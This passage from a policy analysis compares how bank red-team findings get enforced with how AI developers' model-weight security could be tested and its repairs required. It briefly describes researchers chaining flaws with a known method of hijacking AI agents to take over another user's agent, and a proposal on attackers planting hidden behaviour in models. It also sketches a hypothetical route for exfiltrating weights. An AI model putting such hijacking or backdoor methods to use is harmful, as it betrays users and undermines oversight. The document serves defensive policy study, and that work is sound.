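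The Defense Department's inspector general later found a simpler reason why weaknesses stayed open. No organisation was responsible for making sure that the department's commands and agencies acted on what its red teams found, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020). The department also had no process for holding them responsible. MeriTalk adds that commands and agencies had not assessed how the vulnerabilities affected their missions or prioritised the resources needed to address them.

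A bank's remediation plan covers most of these gaps, because every finding has an owner, a priority and a date. The US Department of Defense's inspector general (DoD OIG) made a similar recommendation to US Southern Command, which runs military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. It said the command should rank every open vulnerability by risk, repair the serious ones immediately, and put any it couldn't repair at once into an approved plan with milestones.

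The problem persists. In a later audit of critical infrastructure, with recommendations numbered for 2025, DoD OIG asked the Navy to set expectations for dealing with vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had found but nobody had mitigated. DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) might have produced a repair rate for weapon programmes, but the office appears to have terminated it.

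The closest available rates are for auditors' recommendations rather than weaknesses that testers exploit. The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) counted these recommendations in 2019 and again a year later. The inspector general of the Energy Department, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, did the same for fiscal year 2024 (DOE OIG, 2025).

| Department | Date | Recommendations closed | Still open |
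|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | September 2019 | 200 of 530 (38%) | 330 |
| Defense | August 2020 | 197 of 656 (30%) | 459 |
| Energy | Fiscal year 2024 | 19 of 63 (30%) | 44 |

An auditor's recommendation can be much harder to carry out than a technical repair. It might require a new policy for a whole department, whereas the imaginary bank changed its exposed password in two days. The Defense Department's totals also include recent recommendations that officials had little time to address, although the oldest open ones dated from 2011. The Energy Department closed 19 recommendations and received 79 new ones in the same year, so its backlog grew.

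Even so, these figures give reason to doubt that follow-up alone is enough. The auditors recorded and tracked their recommendations and came back every year, but most were still open. An inspector general can make and publicise recommendations but can't order a department to carry them out. Banks know that their supervisors can do more than that.

The arithmetic from the start of this section gives very different results for a military programme and a closely supervised bank. Suppose the programme repairs 5% of its findings, as in GAO's worst example, and a grade would raise that to 50%. The grade would be worth having unless it led the programme to hide more than 90% of its weaknesses. If the bank already repairs 85%, a grade could raise that to 100% at most, and it would do harm if it led the bank to hide more than 15%. The case against grading therefore depends heavily on how well somebody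 enforces the repairs.

### Bank stress tests without a pass mark

Financial authorities have removed verdicts before, from stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. In 2014, the European Banking Authority (EBA) applied minimum capital levels to 123 banks, and 24 fell short. In 2016, it removed those minimums. The earlier tests were meant to identify banks that needed to raise capital quickly, but by then most had done so. The EBA wanted supervisors to use the new results in their regular reviews instead.

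The EBA removed the pass mark from its 2016 stress test but still published each bank's figures, so readers could reach their own verdicts and investors could apply as much pressure as before. The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi ended the test's scenario with negative capital, and on publication day it announced a plan to raise €5 billion. Banks face no such pressure after a threat-led test, because the results stay confidential.

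In the United States, the Federal Reserve could reject a large bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks on qualitative grounds if it found the bank's risk management or planning inadequate, even if the bank had enough capital. It rejected Citigroup's plan on these grounds in 2014. Citigroup improved its planning, and the Federal Reserve accepted its next plan in 2015. From 2019, the Federal Reserve stopped using qualitative objections for most large banks, explaining that their planning had improved and that it would continue to examine that planning through ordinary supervision.

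The Citigroup case supports the view that penalties lead to repairs, though it is only one bank. The effect of removing verdicts is much harder to measure, because authorities on both sides of the Atlantic removed them after banks had already improved. Finding well-run banks afterwards therefore doesn't show that removing verdicts helped. The order of events might even suggest that an authority should begin with verdicts and relax them once firms have built good habits. TIBER instead began with trust and voluntary participation.

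Stress tests also provide a firmer basis for a verdict than red-team tests do. All the banks in a stress test face the same hypothetical recession, and the result is a capital ratio that an official can compare with a minimum. In red-team tests, the attackers, testers and leg-ups differ from bank to bank, and there is no comparable figure.

In 2020, the Federal Reserve began to set part of each large bank's capital requirement according to its losses in the stress test. The requirement rises with the losses, instead of depending on whether the bank passes or fails. Banks still face a penalty for larger losses, but they have less reason to shade their figures just to pass.

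A cyber supervisor could borrow the idea by penalising overdue repairs but not the findings themselves. The imaginary bank would pay nothing for losing its payment system to the red team in March 2027, but it would pay for every month after March 2028 in which passwords remained outside the new store. It would still have some reason to hide a weakness that was expensive to repair, and a strong reason to ask for generous deadlines, so the supervisor would have to be strict when agreeing the plan.

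## Who could require repairs at AI developers

A supervisor can penalise overdue repairs only if the law allows it. European and British bank supervisors have this power, among many others. AI developers have no comparable supervisor. Some authorities can fine them or demand documents, and American and British officials test their models, but no government appears to have announced a test of whether someone could steal the models' weights.

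### If the imaginary bank stopped repairing

Suppose that by 31 March 2028 the imaginary bank has moved only half of its passwords to the encrypted store. It tells its supervisors that the rest must wait two more years because its engineers are busy.

The ECB gets its powers over large banks from Council Regulation 1024/2013. Under Articles 10 to 12, it can demand documents, question staff and inspect the bank's offices. Under Article 16, it can require a better plan with an earlier deadline, restrict parts of the bank's business, require more capital or remove members of the board. For instance, it could forbid the bank to take on new corporate payment customers until the bank has moved the last password. It can also withdraw the bank's licence, which the bank needs to take deposits.

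The ECB can use Article 16 if it shows that the bank has broken a rule, or if its regular review finds that the bank doesn't manage its risks soundly. The second ground suits a test without a grade, because losing a flag to a red team doesn't break a rule.

DORA adds powers that also cover insurers, trading venues and other financial firms. Under Article 50, every competent authority must be able to see and copy any relevant document, inspect firms on site, summon their representatives and order corrective measures. The authority can also make a firm stop a practice, name the firm publicly and penalise the board members responsible.

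The corrective measures apply to breaches of DORA, but failing to repair a finding can become a breach. Article 24 requires firms to have procedures for fixing every problem their tests reveal and for checking that each one has been fully dealt with. A bank that abandons its repairs halfway would struggle to show that it follows these procedures.

DORA leaves fines to the member states, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) finds that the national maximums differ considerably. Under Article 51, authorities must consider whether the firm acted intentionally, how long the breach lasted, what the firm saved by it and how well it cooperated. A bank that hid its delay would therefore probably pay more than one that reported it early. The authority must give reasons for its decision, and the bank can appeal.

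In Britain, a firm that ignored its CBEST plan would face regulators with powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. They can demand information under section 165, commission a report from an outside expert at the firm's expense under section 166, restrict what the firm does under sections 55L and 55M, and fine it under section 206.

### Government tests of what models can do

Officials test AI developers' products. News reports often call these tests security reviews, but most of the tests examine what a model can do for its user.

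In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, as its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

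In this kind of evaluation, the testers already have access to the model. They might ask it to find a flaw in a power company's software, then check whether the flaw is real. In a test of weight security, the testers would start outside the developer's network and try to obtain the model's weights. A developer could have a harmless model on an unprotected server, or a dangerous one in a well-guarded data centre.

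Tests of a model's abilities are related to tests of its security, because the abilities determine how much harm a thief could do with the model. A government that tests only abilities learns which models' weights would be most harmful if stolen, but not how hard they would be to steal.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, has the same gap. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

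The order doesn't require a developer whose model is covered to guard the weights any better. Its section on frontier models mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the access that developers give the government, to protect the model while officials handle it. The order also rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence or permit.

CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* reports that an earlier draft had more compulsory elements and a review period of up to 90 days, but collapsed in mid-May after industry leaders lobbied against it. The government finished the voluntary framework on time but hasn't released it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* describes a letter of 3 August in which five Democratic senators asked what appeal or remediation process developers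 would have. Published rules cover both appeals and remediation for banks.

British officials also focus on the models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the government's AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. According to CyberScoop, the institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, and OpenAI gave it prototypes that the public never saw.

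Some of this work resembles penetration testing. Researchers found flaws in an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and the company's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit them. According to CyberScoop, the researchers combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI systems and could then take over another user's agent half the time. Red teams at banks similarly combine several minor weaknesses into one serious attack. But the researchers reached only a customer's session and did not get into the storage that holds the model's weights.

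Developers also sometimes repair what these evaluators find. Anthropic fixed weaknesses in its safeguards that its work with CAISI had revealed, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). So a tester without legal powers can get some repairs made, especially when they are cheap and the developer wants them anyway, but rebuilding a data centre's network is expensive and slow.

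### The missing test of weight security

There is no public record of a government red team trying to steal an AI developer's weights, or a harmless file in their place, and no government has published a method, a result or a list of participants for such a test. An intelligence agency may have run one in secret, and the developer would have little reason to mention it.

The nearest thing to a power to require repairs at AI developers is a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. It gave the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure leading AI technology. The partnerships may include joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security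 at data centres.

"AI red-team exercises" usually means attempts to make a model misbehave, though it could also mean attacks on a company's network. Even in that broader sense, the exercises are optional for both sides. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memo tells agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. An unwilling developer can still stay out.

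Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that the government go further and have teams from the US intelligence agencies test the security of the infrastructure that developers use to build and run AI. Their main worry is what they call subversion, in which an attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model. A foreign state might secretly cause a model to write faulty code for American users. The exercises would also be useful against theft, because an intruder who can alter a model's weights can usually copy them too. But a thief still has to get terabytes of data out of the building, and a test designed around tampering could miss that step.

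The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that companies can't protect their unreleased models without government help. Testing before release comes too late to secure a model's weights, because the weights exist as soon as training starts and the developer may use the model internally for months before offering evaluators a copy.

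### The EU's security duty

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to protect weights. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble lists model theft among the dangers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as it did for the leading models.

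Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has weaker tools for finding out whether the security is good. Article 92 lets it test the model's abilities by giving it access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. A red team would also need permission to deceive employees, search shared drives and walk into offices. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention such permission, or the power to inspect sites, which DORA gives to financial authorities. The Commission could argue that "other technical means"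 cover a simulated attack, but a developer could challenge that in court, and the testers would lose the element of surprise during the case.

In practice, developers arrange their own security tests. Those that signed the EU's code of practice have also agreed to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, including its security measures. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the AI Act.

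If the Commission did learn of a serious weakness, Article 93 would let it ask the developer to reduce the risk, provided an evaluation had raised a serious and substantiated concern. A developer that refused would risk a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Withdrawal would hurt the developer's revenue, but it wouldn't protect the weights, which could still be on a badly guarded server outside the EU.

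### California, New York and the question of audits

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks the law or doesn't follow its own framework.

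A developer can therefore be fined for failing to deliver strong security it promised, while one that promises little runs little risk of a fine. The law sets no minimum level of protection and gives no official the power to order a particular repair. Even the theft of a model's weights may not trigger the law's reporting duty, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. By the time anyone can show that, the thief may have had the model for years.

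California legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the bill before they passed it in September 2025. In Illinois, some legislators have sought yearly outside audits since 2025. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own framework, which nobody in California is required to do. But an auditor who works from the framework can't hold the developer to a stricter standard, and may miss stray files, as a CMMC assessor may. The developer also decides what to repair unless the law names an official who receives the audit report and can act on it.

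New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it creates an office for AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. The new office can therefore draw on colleagues who know how to follow up a security finding. It won't have the department's strongest powers, however, because AI developers don't need a licence that the department could revoke.

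A security expert quoted by CPO Magazine points out that the June executive order leaves these state laws in place. The expert adds that the order brings more national security agencies into model testing without giving them more legal authority.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee the results. Both the internal team and the committee must ensure the company fixes any problems.

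That resembles a bank's arrangements in that there is an outside check and senior people have to answer for the repairs. But the accord calls for monitoring what models can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into systems in unintended ways. It treats the model as a possible intruder and doesn't mention that somebody might steal it, although a company could ask its auditor to look at that too.

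The government has no role in the checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The reports go to the board committee, and if the committee accepts a weak repair, no one has to tell the government.

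David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, says the accord is no substitute for firm legislation, according to América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto*. He adds that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. The imaginary bank needed almost 16 months to get from the notification to the summary report. For results to stay relevant, a tester would have to test the systems that hold the weights, because those systems change less often than the models do.

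The accord may be partly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The agency might have a case against a company that publicly promised outside audits and never held any. That would punish the broken promise but wouldn't fix the vulnerability in the network.

The US government has more influence as a customer. In the June memorandum, the White House tells national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include assuring the confidentiality of AI systems. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. A military buyer could use this to press a developer to repair a weakness, but the threat would work only if the developer would rather make the repair than lose the contract. The buyer would also need to know about the weakness, which nobody is required to disclose to it.

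### Britain has the testers without the supervisor

The UK has no law that makes AI developers protect their model weights. Its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, advises companies on securing models and infrastructure but is voluntary. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and isn't a regulator.

British officials know from their work with banks how to run a threat-led test, and the institute has technical staff that many governments would like to have. It could probably persuade a developer to take part in a CBEST-style attack on its weight storage. If the testers found a route to the weights and the developer decided not to close it, the institute could complain to ministers, refuse to work with the company again or go to the newspapers. Publishing the route would help thieves, so the last threat isn't very credible.

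The table compares these arrangements with DORA.

| Arrangement | Does it cover weight security? | Who tests? | Who sees the findings? | Who can order a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for banks | No; it covers the systems behind a bank's critical or important functions | A red team that the bank normally hires | The bank, the test manager and, in summary, the supervisors | The supervisor |
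| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The developer; the Commission can evaluate the model | The developer; the Commission can demand documents | The Commission can request measures and fine a refusal |
| California's law | Only through the developer's own framework | Whoever the developer chooses | The developer | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's law, from 2027 | Mainly through the developer's own framework | Whoever the developer chooses | The developer; the new office receives the reports that the law requires | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties |
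| White House accord | Not by name | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | The company and its board committee | The company's own board committee |
| CAISI and the June order | No; they cover what models can do | US officials | The officials and, as appropriate, the developer | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | No; it tests models and their safeguards | The institute | The institute and the developer | Nobody |

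### Finding people who may run the test

A government that wanted to imitate a state's attack on a developer would need suitable testers as well as new legal powers. Most people who know how the best intelligence agencies break into networks learned it by working for one. They need a security clearance to use those methods and are not allowed to explain them to anyone without a clearance.

An NSA team testing an AI developer would have a conflict of interest when writing its report. Suppose the team gets into the developer's network through a flaw in a widely used firewall that only the NSA knows about. If the team reports the flaw, the developer and eventually the manufacturer can fix it, but the NSA loses a way into foreign networks. If the team doesn't report it, the developer learns that it has a problem but not what to repair. The US government has an interagency procedure for deciding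 whether to disclose such flaws, but the developer has no say in it. A bank's red team doesn't have this conflict because it works for the bank.

Testers who have worked at AI companies bring a different conflict of interest. The British institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff, according to The Star, so some of them may have to judge former colleagues' work. Such ties can also draw political opposition. Collin Burns, the appointed director of CAISI, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. SecureWorld reports that he lost it after four days because White House officials objected to his links with Anthropic.

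Developers would also have doubts about letting the government into their networks. In March 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons. The designation, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian", kept defence contractors from using the models in government work. A company in such a dispute would be reluctant to let a team from the same government into its network, and might suspect that the government would use a list of its weaknesses against it in the next dispute. The NSA also has its own interest in the models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency is taking a key role in the voluntary tests.

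Testers could steal the weights or leave a backdoor that someone else could use. For bank tests, the European Commission requires testers to remove their backdoors afterwards, securely delete captured passwords and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Insurance can't undo the theft of a model, so testers should try to steal a harmless file and never access the real weights.

### Keeping findings secret when there are only five developers

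Anonymous lessons from CBEST and TIBER-EU tests are safe to publish because they could have come from any of many banks. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so if it reported that one of them kept model weights on employees' laptops, a thief would need to investigate only five companies. A technical detail, such as the type of chip in the data centre, could narrow the list to one.

The authority could wait until the developer had repaired the weakness, or tell the other four privately. A private warning would spread the lesson faster, but the developers compete, and some would guess whose weakness it was. Buyers and the public would learn nothing either way, so they couldn't tell whether the testing had achieved anything.

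Someone also has to store the findings. A file describing how to break into all five leading developers would be one of the most valuable things a spy could steal, and governments have failed to protect similar secrets. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread to computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

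Article 55 of the European Union's DORA requires professional secrecy from everyone who works or has worked for a financial authority, including outside auditors and experts. Authorities normally have to publish the penalties they impose, but Article 54 lets them delay publication, withhold the firm's name or publish nothing if naming the firm would do disproportionate damage. An authority for AI would need similar exceptions, though withholding a developer's name would do little to hide its identity when there are only five candidates.

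### When somebody else owns the computers

Many developers rent their computing power, so their models' weights are often stored on machines that belong to a cloud provider. A developer can invite a red team to attack its own accounts, but it can't authorize an attack on the provider's buildings, administrators or shared systems. Testers who attacked those without the provider's consent would probably be committing a crime.

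A test limited to the developer's accounts could miss the easiest route. Suppose the developer protects its accounts with physical security keys, but one of the provider's engineers can copy any disk in the data centre. The red team would spend 12 weeks failing to get past the keys and never test the route a spy would use, which is to recruit the engineer.

The European Commission standards for bank tests address part of this problem. They let staff from an outside technology company join the control team, and they let several banks that depend on the same company take part in a pooled test. Two AI developers with the same cloud provider could also pool their tests, which would spare the provider a second attack. But the developers would have to trust each other with some of the results, and the provider would have to agree. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to leading developers,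 didn't sign the White House accord.

DORA also gives authorities some power over cloud providers that many banks depend on. In November 2025, the EU's financial authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lead overseer examines each company and issues recommendations. If a provider ignores them, an authority can ultimately require banks to suspend or end their contracts with it. The providers pay for this oversight through fees proportional to their turnover.

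An overseer might discover during this work that too many of a provider's engineers can copy customers' disks. That would matter to any AI developer with weights on those disks. But the overseer's task is to protect the financial sector, and secrecy rules forbid it to share confidential findings with other authorities, including the one responsible for AI, unless EU or national law allows it.

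## Combining findings with restrictions when a loss cannot be undone

Even if a government had suitable testers, willing cloud providers and every power that a bank supervisor has, copying the financial model could still be a mistake, because that model gives the tested firm months to fix its weaknesses. A bank can often restore its services and reverse some payments after an attack, but a developer can't recall stolen weights. The longer a route to the weights stays open, the more time somebody has to make a permanent copy. This risk is the strongest objection to relying on findings and a remediation plan alone.

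### Stolen weights and stolen records

Some losses at banks can't be undone either. Customers can't change their dates of birth or payment histories after someone steals that data, and stolen money isn't always recoverable. Thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and years later the bank had recovered only part of it.

Authorities also rely on remediation plans when stolen data can't be taken back. Mitch and colleagues, the RAND researchers who proposed a certification scheme for AI developers, write that widespread thefts of health records and payment card data led to US security rules for those industries. A hospital that breaks the rules on health records often has to follow a remediation plan with deadlines, and officials seem to save punishment for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. Stolen health records are as hard to take back as a stolen model, so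 irreversibility alone doesn't justify treating AI developers more strictly than hospitals.

When criminals steal a million bank records, the bank knows which customers to warn and can replace their cards and compensate them. A stolen AI model could harm people who have never heard of its developer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public, and a thief could do the same with a stolen copy. If the developer later discovered that the model had a dangerous ability, it could withdraw its own version but not the thief's.

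Chemical plants and nuclear reactors are closer comparisons than banks. A security failure there may hurt outsiders more than the operator, so the operator has too little reason to pay for prevention. Mitch and colleagues explain that the US government set security rules for both industries to prevent disasters, and that the nuclear regulator can suspend a plant's licence.

Restrictions also disrupt some organizations more than others. A hospital that locked its records until it had rebuilt its network would endanger patients, and a bank can't stop making payments for nine months. An AI developer can often keep most of its staff from accessing the model weights and still serve its customers.

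But the loss of a model matters less as other models catch up. The Chinese company Moonshot says Kimi K3, whose weights are public, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. A thief would gain little from stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download. Special restrictions therefore make the most sense for models with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has yet, and an authority could lift the restrictions as a model ages.

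### What nine months of repair could cost

Suppose testers find a route to a model's weights, and the chance that a thief would use it within a year is 10%. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the chance of theft during a fraction t of the year is 1 − 0.9^t. If the route stays open for nine months, the chance is about 7.6%. If the developer closes it within 14 days, the chance is about 0.4%.

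The 10% is invented, and so are the two other yearly rates in the table.

| Time until the route closes | Chance of theft at 1% a year | At 10% a year | At 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 0.08% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Nine months | 0.8% | 7.6% | 40.5% |

The ratio between the rows is more reliable than the percentages. At all three rates, the risk over nine months is 15 to 20 times the risk over 14 days.

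The calculation leaves out the time before the test. If the route had already been open for a year, there was a 10% chance that somebody had used it, and closing it quickly won't recover any copy already stolen. The developer would have to close the route and also search its logs for signs of an earlier theft.

A developer whose repairs take nine months also isn't always exposed for all nine. The imaginary bank changed its exposed password two days after the attack and then spent a year on the underlying causes. A developer with an equally simple fix could close its route just as fast, even if the last measure in its plan were months away. It would still be exposed to similar routes that the testers hadn't found, but no restriction could target those. The objection is therefore most serious when the quick fix is disruptive, for instance because the developer's own researchers depend on the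 same route.

In that case, the developer's interests may differ from everybody else's. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million and other people $2 billion, and closing the route early would cost $50 million in lost work. If the chance of theft is 10% a year while the route is open, closing it after 14 days instead of nine months lowers that chance by about 7.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $14 million to the developer, which would therefore be better off financially leaving the route open. Counting other people's losses as well, the reduction is worth about $158 million, more than three times the cost of closing the route. These figures are also invented, but the same conflict can arise when outsiders bear most of the harm.

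### Four options from RAND researchers

Mitch and colleagues looked for solutions in industries that already have security rules. Their table lists eight sets of rules, although they count seven case studies. The rules cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, contractors' handling of classified information, defence contractors' handling of other sensitive information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, but relatively few worked for an AI developer at the time.

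In several of these industries, written rules alone weren't enough. For years, some electricity companies didn't fully follow voluntary grid standards, until a 2005 law made it possible to penalise them. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments, then found widespread violations when it began to audit a sample. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% from 2010 to 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. The law behind the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce them.

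The researchers set out and rate four options for AI developers. The ratings are their own judgements. They had too little public data on firms' security to determine which existing regime works best.

| Option | Who has to take part | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards under a new law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
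| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Government red teams appear in both the strictest and the loosest option. Under self-regulation, the NSA or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could test a developer that asked for help, but the developer could ignore the report. Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about foreign hackers and take longer than private firms, which typically spend two or three months on such work. CISA once spent eight months attacking a federal agency. The researchers expect some developers to refuse such tests for fear of exposing trade secrets or attracting more government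 scrutiny, so they suggest starting with open exercises in which attackers and defenders cooperate.

The mandatory option, called SAFE-AI, is the only one that combines government penetration tests with penalties. A developer's duties would depend on how much computing it used to train its model. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would have to plan its defences against states, undergo regular audits and let government testers attack its systems.

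If a developer failed an audit or broke a rule, the regulator would normally start with a corrective action plan. The researchers suggest deadlines of 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, which the regulator could adjust at monthly meetings. A developer that didn't carry out its plan would face fines that rise with the severity of the violation. For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could halt the training or deployment of leading models until the developer had fixed critical problems.

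A 30-day deadline would achieve most of what a 14-day one would. At the invented rate of 10% a year, it would cut the chance of theft from 7.6% to 0.9%, provided the regulator didn't extend the deadline.

The fines might not be enough to enforce the deadline. In the researchers' example, a critical violation costs $10 million at once and $5 million for each further day, but total fines can't exceed a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would reach its $100 million limit after 18 days. After that, its fines would stop rising, and only the threat of a suspension would still pressure it to comply.

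SAFE-AI also names no test result that would by itself restrict a developer. The regulator would use the testers' results to recommend improvements. If testers reached the weights, the regulator could argue that this was a severe violation and order a suspension. But it would be judging the severity after seeing the result, with the developer's lawyers arguing the opposite and perhaps a product launch a week away.

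### Restrictions fixed before the test

An authority could close this gap by announcing, before any attack begins, a few results that would automatically trigger a restriction if the testers achieved them. The restriction would last until a retest. The authority would still report all findings in full, and it would never give a pass, because a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

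Developers have already accepted a version of this idea. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment among the common components of developers' safety policies. Those conditions depend on the model's capabilities, and each developer judges for itself whether they apply. Under the design described here, restrictions would depend on what the testers did, and the authority would confirm it.

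People disagree about whether an outside evaluator should have the power to block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework can't do so, and contrasts this with another framework that includes the power to block or reverse deployments that fail.

A test of weight security might use the following conditions, with a harmless file stored next to the weights under the same access rights.

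| Result of the attack | Restriction until the retest |
|---|---|
| Starting from outside, the testers copy the file out of the network | The developer closes the route within 14 days, lets only a short list of staff reach the weights, and puts no more capable model on the same systems |
| Starting with an ordinary employee's account, the testers copy the file out | The same |
| The file leaves the network and the defenders don't notice within a day | The developer caps the amount of data that can leave the weight storage |

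The logs are enough to establish whether each result occurred. "The testers found serious weaknesses" would be a poor condition, because people could argue for weeks about what counts as serious.

The choice of restriction matters as much as the condition. Closing the route the testers used and limiting access protect the weights that already exist. Delaying a model's deployment protects them much less, because the files stay in the same storage, though it avoids putting more copies on customer-facing servers. Pausing training only keeps the developer from creating a more valuable model on systems that testers have just broken into, and doesn't protect the current weights. If an authority halted a launch but left the route open, it would penalize the developer without making the existing weights harder to steal.

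In the retest, testers only repeat the steps that worked, try obvious variations, and check how the developer has changed the system. If the attack no longer works, the authority lifts the restriction and states that this route is closed, but not that the weights are safe.

### One developer under three systems

A hypothetical developer keeps its best model in a single data centre, and a red team attacks it for 12 weeks. The team's forged emails fool nobody, so after a month the control team gives it a leg-up, an ordinary researcher's account. The testers use it to find a program that copies model files to research servers every night. The program's account can read the weight storage, and its password is in a script that every researcher can open. In the eighth week the testers use the program's account to send the harmless file to a computer outside the company, and nobody notices.

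The developer could switch the account off in an afternoon, but a third of its experiments depend on the nightly copies. A lasting fix, which would let researchers run experiments without handling the files, would take nine months.

The authority must first decide how much the leg-up matters. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance per year of getting a researcher's account, and a 50% chance of finding the route from there. The yearly risk is then 10%, as in the calculation above. If outsiders could almost never get an account, the risk would be much lower, and a restriction would be harder to justify.

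An attacker may already have an employee's access because they are an employee. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven and doesn't concern model weights, but it suggests that an ordinary employee's account is a realistic starting point for a test. An administrator's account would give testers a bigger leg-up, and an authority might reasonably leave it out of the conditions.

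*Under findings only*, the developer receives a full report and writes a remediation plan that marks the finding as critical and promises the lasting repair in nine months. The developer keeps the nightly copies running in the meantime. A bank supervisor could reject such a plan from a bank, but no authority has clear power to reject one from an AI developer. A careful developer might switch off the account anyway, in which case the outcome would be as good as under any other system.

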